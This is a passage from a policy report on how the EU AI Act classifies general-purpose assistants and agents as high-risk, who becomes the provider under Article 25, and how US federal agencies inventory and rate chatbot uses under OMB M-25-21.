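The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, objected to this part of the draft. In its response of 15 July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), BSA tells the Commission that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". It wants contracts and usage policies to count when a provider actively uses them to limit high-risk uses, and it asks for examples of sufficient limits. It would also like a rule that a system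 isn't high-risk if the provider presents it as general-purpose and makes clear that it was not designed for specific high-risk uses.

BSA mainly argues that a provider may not control how customers use a general-purpose system. The provider may be unable to see what they do with it, and at the time of sale there may be no high-risk use to classify. BSA would make the customer who chooses a high-risk use responsible for it, including for classifying the resulting system. For the regulated-product route, it similarly asks that a statement in the contract or documentation be enough to show that a system has no safety function.

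The claim about eliminating the category is exaggerated. The Act defines general-purpose systems by what they can do, so a system can be both general-purpose and high-risk, and paragraph 12 gives providers a way to avoid high-risk status. But the approach would make that status the default for broadly marketed assistants, which is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. Article 25 expressly covers cases where a customer turns a general-purpose system that is not high-risk into one that is. That provision would apply much less often if most of these systems were high-risk from the day they went on sale.

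BSA could also argue from the Digital Omnibus, although it doesn't. The Omnibus's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images covers systems intended for that purpose and, separately, systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators evidently know how to write a rule that is based on foreseeable outcomes and takes safeguards into account, but they didn't write one into Article 6.

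A provider also has to show that a high-risk system is suitable for its intended purpose. If an assistant's purpose includes hiring, lending, marking exams and assessing asylum claims, the provider needs evidence for each use. Few providers could produce all that evidence, so most would presumably add exclusions to all their materials and keep selling the same product.

The argument for the Commission's approach is that providers define the intended purpose themselves. If a line in the terms of service were always enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category, a vendor could demonstrate its assistant to recruiters, collect the licence fees and leave its customers with all the duties. Those customers usually know much less than the vendor about how the model was trained and where it fails. BSA's preferred rule would come close to permitting this arrangement, since a vendor could truthfully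 tell a recruitment agency that it hadn't designed its assistant specifically for recruitment. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall's warning about "risk hacking" applies here too, because adding a sentence to a contract is about the easiest way to get a lower risk category.

Consistent exclusions would help somewhat even if the product stayed the same. A recruiter is more likely to see a warning in the assistant's instructions than one in a contract that only the legal department has read, and an intake team could copy the exclusions directly into its approval.

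The rule on contradictory marketing is easier to defend than the rule on silence. A vendor that advertises shortlisting does intend its product for recruitment in the ordinary sense, and Article 3(12) expressly includes promotional materials. But if a vendor advertises an assistant for general office work and doesn't mention recruitment, it may not have considered that use, so saying it "intended" recruitment stretches the word considerably. The Commission could keep the first rule and soften the second by listing exclusions it would accept, as BSA has asked.

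The Commission will have unusual influence over how this turns out. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office has exclusive power to supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions, such as areas that have their own specialist supervisors. This covers an assistant whose vendor also trains the underlying model. The Commission, which wrote paragraph 12, will therefore also enforce Article 6 for those products through its AI Office. National authorities will supervise assistants built on another company's model, as well as most deployers.

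### Agents and combined systems

The Act has no separate risk category for agents. The term "agentic AI" appears in an annex added by the Omnibus, but only in a list of codes for the technologies a conformity assessment body is qualified to assess. Like any other system, an agent is high-risk if its intended purpose brings it under Article 6.

A firm can divide a task among several agents, which can make it unclear where one system ends and the next begins. In paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It wants to stop firms from avoiding the category by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

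The firm might replace the recruiter's prompts with three agents. The first extracts qualifications from CVs and files them in a database, the second scores each applicant against the job advert, and the third invites the ten best to an interview. The first agent would probably be exempt if it worked alone, since the Commission exempts a system that organises CV information for recruiters to search. Here the second agent uses its output to score applicants, so it loses the exemption and the three agents together form one high-risk system. If the recruiter chose the candidates and an agent only arranged the interviews, that agent would stay exempt under paragraph 76, because its task is separable from the selection and doesn't influence it.

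In paragraph 90, the European Commission denies the Article 6(3) exceptions to a system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. On a literal reading, the interview-scheduling agent would lose its exemption just because it was connected to other agents. This is probably a drafting error. The paragraph refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when the intended reference seems to be paragraph 75. Firms that build such tools may want to check the final wording.

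Paragraph 75 treats the combined components as a single system but doesn't name its provider. BSA objects that this makes the developer of one component responsible for the whole high-risk system, but the paragraph doesn't go quite that far. A company that sold a document-sorting tool without recruitment in mind could still argue that recruitment was never the tool's intended purpose. That argument is weaker for the vendor of a general-purpose component, because paragraph 12 may already have attributed that purpose to the component.

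Agents could also be less likely to pass the test in paragraph 12. An assistant that only produces text leaves the user to act on it, whereas an agent with access to email, personnel files and customer accounts can complete the whole task. The more tools a vendor connects, the more high-risk uses become feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that supplied a ready-made connection to recruitment software could hardly claim to have excluded recruitment. Asking a person to approve each action wouldn't change the category, for the same reason that the clerk's confirmation doesn't.

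### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules are not yet in application. The European Union postponed them in the Omnibus, including the classification rules in Article 6 themselves:

| Route | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

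A firm that assesses an assistant in December 2026 is therefore predicting a legal category that will take effect a year later, possibly under revised guidelines. The prediction is still useful because a contract signed now may well run past December 2027. Some deployers of Annex III systems will also need time to prepare a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights. This becomes compulsory on the day the category takes effect. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

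The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The May draft still gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, and BSA asked the Commission to change it to reflect the postponement. The European Union has since tied the cut-off to the new dates of application. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

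The concession fits a product that stays the same for years, but it is less clear how it applies to an assistant whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months. According to the recitals, a provider can keep supplying the same type and model of system while its design remains unchanged, but they don't mention model updates. If a new model counts as a significant change of design, many assistants will lose the concession soon after December 2027.

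## Who is responsible when a customer puts the system to a high-risk use?

Most of the EU's duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, which is normally the vendor. Article 25 of the AI Act can transfer them to a customer, which a firm that bought an assistant for meeting notes may not expect. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

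- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk

The rule on changes of purpose expressly includes general-purpose systems, and it applies even if the customer does no retraining. By contrast, a customer normally becomes the provider of a *model* only by modifying it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

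### What the customer takes on

Articles 16 and 26 of the Act set out most of the duties of providers and deployers.

| | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assigns competent people to oversee the system and tells workers about it | Tests and documents the system, assesses its conformity and registers it |
| Data | Checks the input data, as far as it controls them | Answers for the training, validation and testing data |
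| During use | Follows the provider's instructions, monitors the system and keeps its logs | Runs a quality management system, monitors performance and corrects faults |

According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a provider must also meet EU accessibility rules and prove conformity if an authority makes a reasoned request. A customer that becomes the provider of a system it uses has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

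For recruitment and credit uses, the provider can assess conformity itself instead of paying an outside body. But an employer that bought a chat assistant would still need evidence about a model it didn't train.

### Rebranding and substantial modification

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor's broad marketing can make an assistant high-risk as sold. If a firm renames such an assistant before offering it to staff, the new name alone could make the firm its provider, even if staff only use it to summarise meetings. The rebranding rule lets contracts allocate the provider's obligations differently, so a firm in this position should ask the vendor to keep them.

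A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Those changes would probably be substantial. It is less clear whether it would be substantial to only lower the shortlist cut-off through the provider's own settings, or to extend the system to all the retailer's vacancies. The provider can reduce the doubt by covering such changes in its initial assessment.

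### What the vendor still has to supply

When a customer takes over as provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the customer. The European Union made this duty more specific in the Digital Omnibus. Where relevant, the vendor must supply enough technical documentation for the customer to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

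A vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes high-risk uses to keep its assistant out of that category will therefore often have no duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusions. That customer would have to document a system it didn't build, with no right under this paragraph of the law to the vendor's documents. Read literally, the exemption also leaves the vendor as a provider, because it disapplies the sentence that ends that role. Legislators can hardly have meant that, since the exemption goes on to mention only cooperation and documentation.

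Article 25(4) may offer the customer another way to get help. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The Omnibus added AI models to this list. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

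This paragraph of the Act has no exemption for vendors that exclude high-risk uses. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a vendor must still help a customer that builds the vendor's system into a high-risk one. The vendor may not know this has happened, because the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to tell it, and a vendor with many customers often can't see what they build.

Under Article 25(3), a manufacturer that sells a regulated product under its own name also counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component inside it.

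### When the assistant is already high-risk

The change-of-purpose rule suits a document-search tool that a customer turns into a hiring tool. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because it applies only to systems not already classified as high-risk. If broad marketing has already made the assistant high-risk, its intended purpose includes ranking applicants, so a firm that uses it to rank applicants hasn't changed that purpose and remains a deployer. But if the vendor has validly excluded recruitment, the same use may make the firm the provider.

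| | Broad marketing makes the assistant high-risk | Vendor has validly excluded hiring and lending |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter ranks applicants in the chat window | Vendor is the provider and the firm is a deployer | Firm may become the provider, and the vendor doesn't have to cooperate under Article 25(2) |
| Engineers build the credit application | Firm is the provider of the application | Firm is the provider of the application, and it is unclear how much help the vendor owes |

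The firm is the provider of the credit application in both cases, because its engineers developed a new system for the firm's own use. CERRE reaches a similar conclusion about a company that builds a recruiting tool on a licensed assistant. The tool sends the assistant a prepared prompt with a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons.

CERRE relies on the change-of-purpose rule, which wouldn't apply if the assistant were already high-risk. In that case the firm would most likely still be a provider under Article 3's ordinary definition, because it developed a system and put it into service under its own name.

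The firm's duties for the recruiter's ranking depend on how the vendor wrote its marketing and terms. A firm that bought from a careless vendor would have lighter duties than one that bought from a careful vendor. This is partly fair, since a firm that ignores a clear exclusion has made its own choice, unlike one that relied on an advert for shortlisting. But a vendor that thought its assistant wasn't high-risk probably won't have assessed its conformity or written instructions for ranking applicants, so even as a deployer, the firm would be using a high-risk system that doesn't comply with the Act.

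A vendor might also advertise its assistant for recruitment but exclude lending. If a customer's staff used the chat window to decide credit applications, the change-of-purpose rule wouldn't apply, because the assistant would already be high-risk, but the rule on substantial modification probably would. CERRE thinks a move from one Annex III use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification.

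### Can one prompt change the intended purpose?

BSA argues that when a customer puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use, the customer modifies its intended purpose, which would make the customer the provider. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues similarly that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and so may take on a provider's duties. On either view, a recruiter could take on those duties with the first prompt that puts the system to a high-risk use.

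Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its own materials, such as instructions for use and sales material. A recruiter who types a prompt writes neither, so it is hard to see how the prompt could change that purpose. If every such use did change it, anyone who misused an assistant for an Annex III task would become its provider, and the Act's separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse would have little use in these cases. The recruiter's firm would also become a provider before it could carry out a provider's duties, since a conformity assessment has to come before the system goes into service.

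CERRE is more cautious than BSA about treating customers as providers. It describes HR staff who screen candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it "less clear" that this makes the employer a provider. It has similar doubts about university teachers who use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions but mark the exams by hand. It warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's proportionate approach. Microsoft, which sells a general-purpose assistant, was among the companies that gave CERRE's series support or input. But CERRE's caution doesn't obviously favour vendors, because their own association, BSA, wants customers to take responsibility.

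A rule that counted only formal, written changes of purpose would be too easy to avoid, because a firm could let its recruiters rank every applicant for years without writing anything down. The best reading is probably that the purpose changes when a firm configures the assistant for a high-risk use or knowingly lets that use become routine. Evidence might include a prompt saved and shared by the HR team, an instruction from a manager, or a connection to the applicant database. The Act contains none of these tests. Under them, the firm wouldn't become a provider because the recruiter experimented for an afternoon, but it probably would if it set up a custom "CV ranker" for the whole department.

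The drawback is that some applicants would lose protection. If the vendor has validly excluded recruitment and the recruiter's experiment doesn't change the purpose, the assistant isn't high-risk and neither company has high-risk duties, even if the recruiter ranked 200 people that afternoon. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply. BSA's reading would avoid this, but only by giving the recruiter's firm duties it had no chance to meet in time. An intake team therefore shouldn't base the tier on which company is the legal provider, since a bad ranking harms applicants just as much either way.

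The AI Office will supervise some vendors, while national authorities will supervise most of their customers. Different authorities may therefore decide whether the vendor is responsible and whether the customer is. The AI Office could find the vendor's exclusions too vague, while a national authority finds the same exclusions clear enough to make the customer a provider.

With agents, it can be unclear whether anyone chose the high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs as high-risk. But a manager might ask a general-purpose agent to "fill this vacancy", and the agent might score the applicants without being told to. CERRE considers the change-of-purpose rule poorly suited to such cases and wants guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the firm that runs it.

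### The Commission's guidelines on Article 25

The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the guidelines it planned to develop in 2026. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported the plan in December 2025.

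In its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the European Commission only restates the three situations in Article 25(1) and tells companies to be mindful of them. In a footnote, the Commission promises more detailed explanations in separate guidelines, which were then in preparation. Those guidelines don't appear to have been published by early December 2026, even in draft.

The Commission still has some time because Article 25 is among the postponed high-risk rules, so the recruiter's prompts can't yet make the firm a provider. CERRE wants the guidelines to cover cases where staff gradually start using an assistant for high-risk tasks without the firm deciding they should.

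### What to record at intake

Whatever the final guidelines say, a firm will need to know what the vendor had stated about the tool when the firm approved it. The intake team should record:

- the provider's stated purpose, in the provider's own words, and where it appears
- the uses the provider excludes, and whether it forbids customers to change the system into a high-risk one
- the date and version of the terms, instructions and sales pages

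For the firm's assistant, the entry might read: "This assistant drafts, summarises and searches company documents. It is not for assessing job applicants, staff or borrowers. Customers must not change it into a high-risk system. The terms and instructions are dated 3 February 2027." The recruiter's manager could check this entry before letting the rankings continue, and would see that the firm might become the provider and get no help from the vendor.

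An agent needs a longer entry. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A deploying firm could ask the provider for that list and add any connections the firm makes itself.

The date could affect which company counts as the provider. Suppose the firm starts ranking applicants while the vendor still advertises the system for shortlisting, and the vendor excludes recruitment a year later. The dated copies would help the firm show that it began as a deployer. They would also show when the exclusion took effect. From then on, the firm would have to stop the rankings or risk becoming the provider.

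## How do government inventories record general-purpose tools?

In the US federal government, the review an AI tool needs depends on how an agency uses it. A federal recruiter who starts ranking applicants with a chat assistant has begun a new use, even if the agency has already approved the assistant, and regardless of the purpose the vendor stated. The current rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to all executive branch agencies but doesn't cover national security systems.

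OMB has one category, high-impact AI, instead of a scale from low to high. Every agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must inventory its AI uses at least once a year. The agency's Chief AI Officer maintains the inventory and tracks which uses the agency considers high-impact.

### High-impact AI

AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

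- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The definition depends on what is at stake and how much a decision relies on the output. It doesn't mention the model's size, generality or training compute. If a loan officer asks an assistant to summarise a file before deciding on credit, the summary is probably a principal basis for the decision when the officer reads nothing else, but may not be when the officer also reads the whole file.

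OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. As under EU law, having a clerk confirm credit refusals doesn't take the use out of the high-impact category.

OMB's "principal basis" test is narrower than the one it replaced. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. An AI ranking of applicants that a recruiter consults along with references and interviews might significantly influence who gets the job without being a principal basis for the choice. OMB doesn't define "principal", although the phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one.

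### The presumption and how an agency rebuts it

OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some concern physical safety, such as traffic control, robots that could injure people and the handling of hazardous chemicals. Others concern decisions about individuals, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, loans and benefits. The list also covers federal employment, from pre-employment screening to pay and dismissal. A use that isn't on the list can still meet the definition of high-impact.

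Translation is on the list if the result is legally binding or the interaction directly informs an agency decision. Any official with a general-purpose assistant can ask it for a translation. Translating a canteen notice is not on the list, but translating a claimant's letter in order to decide the claim may be.

To rebut the presumption, an official documents that the use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer. The memorandum doesn't require the Chief AI Officer to approve this determination, but the Chief AI Officer can revisit it at any time and classify the use as high-impact, and must give the determination to OMB on request. The agency must publish a summary of each determination with its justification, unless law or government policy prevents this.

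The presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. This weakens it, because an official can argue that an output isn't a principal basis and that the presumption therefore never applied. Whether the official is right depends on how staff use the output, which an outsider can rarely check from a one-line inventory entry.

### Minimum practices, pilots and waivers

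For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review and the signature of whoever accepts the risk
- monitor the AI for adverse effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
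- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

An agency isn't excused from testing a model because the vendor keeps it secret. OMB tells agencies to then query the service and observe its outputs, or to send the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. For instance, an agency that wanted to use an assistant for hiring could give it a few hundred old applications and compare its rankings across groups of applicants.

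The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the context of use as well as technical faults. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change in the AI's context, scope or intended purpose, and the impact assessment must cover reassessment after such a modification. Finding a new use for an assistant is close to this kind of change. But the duties apply only once an agency has classified a use as high-impact. An assistant approved for meeting summaries needs no impact assessment, so these practices don't oblige anyone to check whether a recruiter has found a new use for it.

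Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People who may interact with a pilot's AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where feasible.

The exemption for pilots gives agencies an incentive to label tools as pilots. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a licence-plate analysis tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had reported the tool as operational since September 2025, but in July 2026 it moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation and removed the information on its safeguards.

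A Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices for a specific application if following them would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on the particular system and context, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. A blanket waiver for a chatbot would be hard to justify under these rules because chatbots are used in such varied contexts.

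OMB relies mainly on each agency's own rules for AI uses that are not high-impact. It told agencies to develop a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI within 270 days, with safeguards and oversight. A general-purpose assistant is therefore likely to start under an acceptable-use policy, and the minimum practices apply only when an agency puts it to a high-impact use.

### What agencies report

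In its guidance for the 2025 inventory, OMB told agencies to report most uses individually but allowed them to report 20 common uses collectively. These include:

- transcribing or summarising a virtual meeting or interview
- writing first drafts of documents
- summarising long reports
- generating code
- searching for agency information
- sorting incoming email

An agency can report a common use of AI once, even if it occurs in many offices. OMB considered it infeasible to list every instance of AI in off-the-shelf software, but the law doesn't allow agencies to leave these uses out. Agencies must report any high-impact use individually, even if it resembles one of the 20 common uses.

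OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a copy of the collective form completed by a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes. It has columns for the use, whether the agency has it, the product and the approximate number of licences or users, but none for risk. It gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of products for drafting documents and searching agency information.

An individual entry includes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor and whether the use is high-impact. It has no field for the underlying model or its version, though NIST recommends recording both for generative AI.

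That omission mattered in 2026, when the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, according to Government Executive. Agencies had mentioned Anthropic's Claude 25 times in the inventory, but nobody could use the form's fields to find every product from another vendor that ran on Claude.

As of early December 2026, OMB doesn't appear to have published guidance for the 2026 inventory, so the categories may still change.

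### The three uses in a federal agency

If the firm in the earlier example were a federal agency that makes loans, its three uses of the same assistant would appear in the inventory as follows.

| | Meeting summaries | Applicant ranking | Credit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agency reports it | Collectively, as a common use | Individually | Individually |
| On the presumed list? | No | Yes, as pre-employment screening, if a principal basis | Yes, as adjudication of loans |
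| High-impact? | Normally not | Depends on the weight of the ranking | Yes, because the output is the decision |
| Minimum practices | None | All, if high-impact | All |

The ranking is the hardest to classify. If the recruiter interviews only the top ten, the ranking is surely a principal basis for rejecting the rest. An agency could reply that the recruiter also looks through the other CVs, and record the use as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The minimum practices then wouldn't apply. This argument would be weaker under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat a system designed to rank candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it.

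OMB's list of common uses explicitly includes summarising an interview, which could be a job interview. If a panel rejects a candidate based on the summary, the agency should report that use individually as high-impact. But the manager who completes the collective form may know only that staff use the assistant for summaries.

### What a chatbot entry can hide

The US International Trade Commission reported only AI uses on the common list. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot in nine of eleven rows, for tasks from drafting to writing code, and each row gives the number of users as "1-100". If someone at the commission had asked Copilot to rank job applicants, those nine rows would be the same, and the agency would have to find out about the ranking and add a separate entry. Nothing suggests that the commission missed a use.

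The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a much larger department, has approached the problem by restricting what staff may type. A single privacy assessment, dated August 2025, covers ChatGPT for all its operating divisions (HHS, 2025). According to the assessment, the system holds account details for between 50,000 and 99,999 people. It lists 23 "known use cases", including summarisation, translation, comparative analysis and "wellness & self-reflection". Some of these are too broad to identify a use in OMB's sense. "Comparative analysis", for example, could mean comparing two statistical reports or two job applicants.

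The rules on inputs are more specific. Staff may not enter personally identifiable information, health records, non-public workforce information or internal material that precedes a decision, among other things. A recruiter who pasted in real CVs would break the rules no matter how much weight the ranking carried. This is a sensible way to control a general-purpose tool, since an employee can recognise a name and address more easily than they can judge whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. It still depends on staff following the rules, and HHS notes that any personal details in a prompt become part of the conversation history.

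A ban on inputs also covers risks to the privacy and security of input data, which OMB excludes from its definition of "risks from the use of AI" and largely leaves to other policies. GAO, Congress's audit office, concludes in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) that OMB's AI guidance doesn't fully address the major privacy risks. GAO recommends more direction for agencies.

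A purpose-built hiring tool is much easier to see in an inventory. ICE deployed an AI tool for screening résumés in January 2026 and labelled it high-impact. FedScoop reports that ICE had retired it by July. The public could follow the tool because it had its own entry. If a recruiter used a chatbot for the same job, the inventory would not show it unless someone reported the use.

### Narrower registers in the UK and Australia

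The UK and Australia limit their records in other ways. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. An internal chat assistant would probably need no record as long as staff used it only for meeting notes. Australia's federal policy is organised around uses, like the US one, but leaves out minor uses.

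Both approaches keep the register short and focus it on serious uses. They also leave an ordinary office assistant off the list at first, whereas the US collective form at least shows that an agency has one. None of these arrangements would by itself reveal the recruiter's ranking, because someone first has to recognise that the use has changed.

### The 2025 count

Federal agencies' recorded AI uses rose 69%, from 2,133 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, and Brookings gives the same percentage. The 2024 total comes from the 23 January 2025 version of OMB's inventory, *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which covers 41 agencies. Government Executive reports a doubling, from 1,757 to 3,611, but its 2024 figure comes from an early, incomplete version, *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which covered 37 agencies.

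Part of the remaining growth comes from NASA's reporting. The agency went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that it had begun to include research and development uses it hadn't previously reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%.

Sources also disagree about the number of agencies in the 2025 inventory. Government Executive gives 56, while Brookings gives 41, as does AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026. Probably 41 agencies reported at least one individual use, while others, like the International Trade Commission, submitted only the collective form. The appropriate count for comparing the 3,611 entries is therefore 41.

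The count is a poor measure of how widely federal staff use chatbots. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three-quarters of the major federal agencies had given at least one leading chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A chatbot that 10,000 people use for common tasks may add nothing to the 3,611, even though a pilot with five users adds one. The count also includes many uses that aren't in operation. According to AI Analytics, agencies listed 1,040 uses as deployed and 1,479 as not yet deployed.

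Earlier inventories made it hard to tell which uses involved generative AI, so GAO's auditors had to confirm this with agencies. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025) reports that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110. About 61% of the generative uses supported internal operations, such as improving written communications or finding information. From 2025, agencies could report many such uses on the collective form, so a later fall in individual entries wouldn't necessarily mean that agencies used generative AI less.

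### How agencies rated their uses

Agencies classified 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, or 12.3%. In the final 2024 inventory, they had placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. Nearly half of the 445 belong to one department, as AI Analytics' figures show:

| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
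| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research. The gap between Veterans Affairs (59%) and HHS (0.4%) is harder to explain. Veterans Affairs treats patients, so it should have more high-impact uses than HHS, which mostly funds and regulates healthcare. But HHS runs public health programmes too, and the size of the gap suggests that the two departments may also read the definition differently.

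It is hard to count how many chatbot uses in this inventory received each rating. Government Executive found 102 uses that ran on some version of Copilot, but doesn't separate them by rating. Searching the high-impact entries for product names would miss many chatbot uses. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* finds that agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries, sometimes with placeholders such as "Not available". Uses reported collectively have no rating. A low number of high-impact chatbot entries would therefore be poor evidence that staff seldom use chatbots for important decisions.

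Brookings found other signs that agencies apply the categories unevenly. Some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices and gave it different risk ratings. This could be correct for a general-purpose tool, because one office may use it to summarise reports while another uses it to assess claims. Different ratings are harder to defend for PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that only predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. One office called it high-impact and another didn't, for what appears to be the same use.

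Within DHS, ICE marked uses as not high-impact when the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection rated similar entries high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the *sole* basis. The two agencies may have been describing different situations, since an output can be a principal basis without being the only one, though Brookings treats the ratings as inconsistent.

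The change of definition had a measurable but limited effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 stayed in the high-impact category and 32 dropped out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses moved into it. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The comparison missed uses whose names had changed, so the true numbers could be higher.

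Agencies listed 110 uses in the 2025 inventory as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because people often combine it with other information. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer and would suit chatbots, whose users rarely record how much an answer influenced them. But it would also cover many trivial cases, such as an official using an assistant to check the grammar of a decision letter.

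### Missing safeguards

The high-impact label didn't reliably lead agencies to report the required safeguards. AI Analytics counted how agencies described the safeguards for all 445 uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
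| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These numbers overstate how much required information is missing, because OMB required it only for fully deployed uses and many of the 445 were still in development or pilots. An agency may also have done the work but left the field blank. Brookings makes the fairer comparison by looking only at deployed high-impact uses, and still finds that more than 85% lacked some required information. It counts "in process" as missing if the AI was already in operation, which seems right because agencies are supposed to finish the test before deployment.

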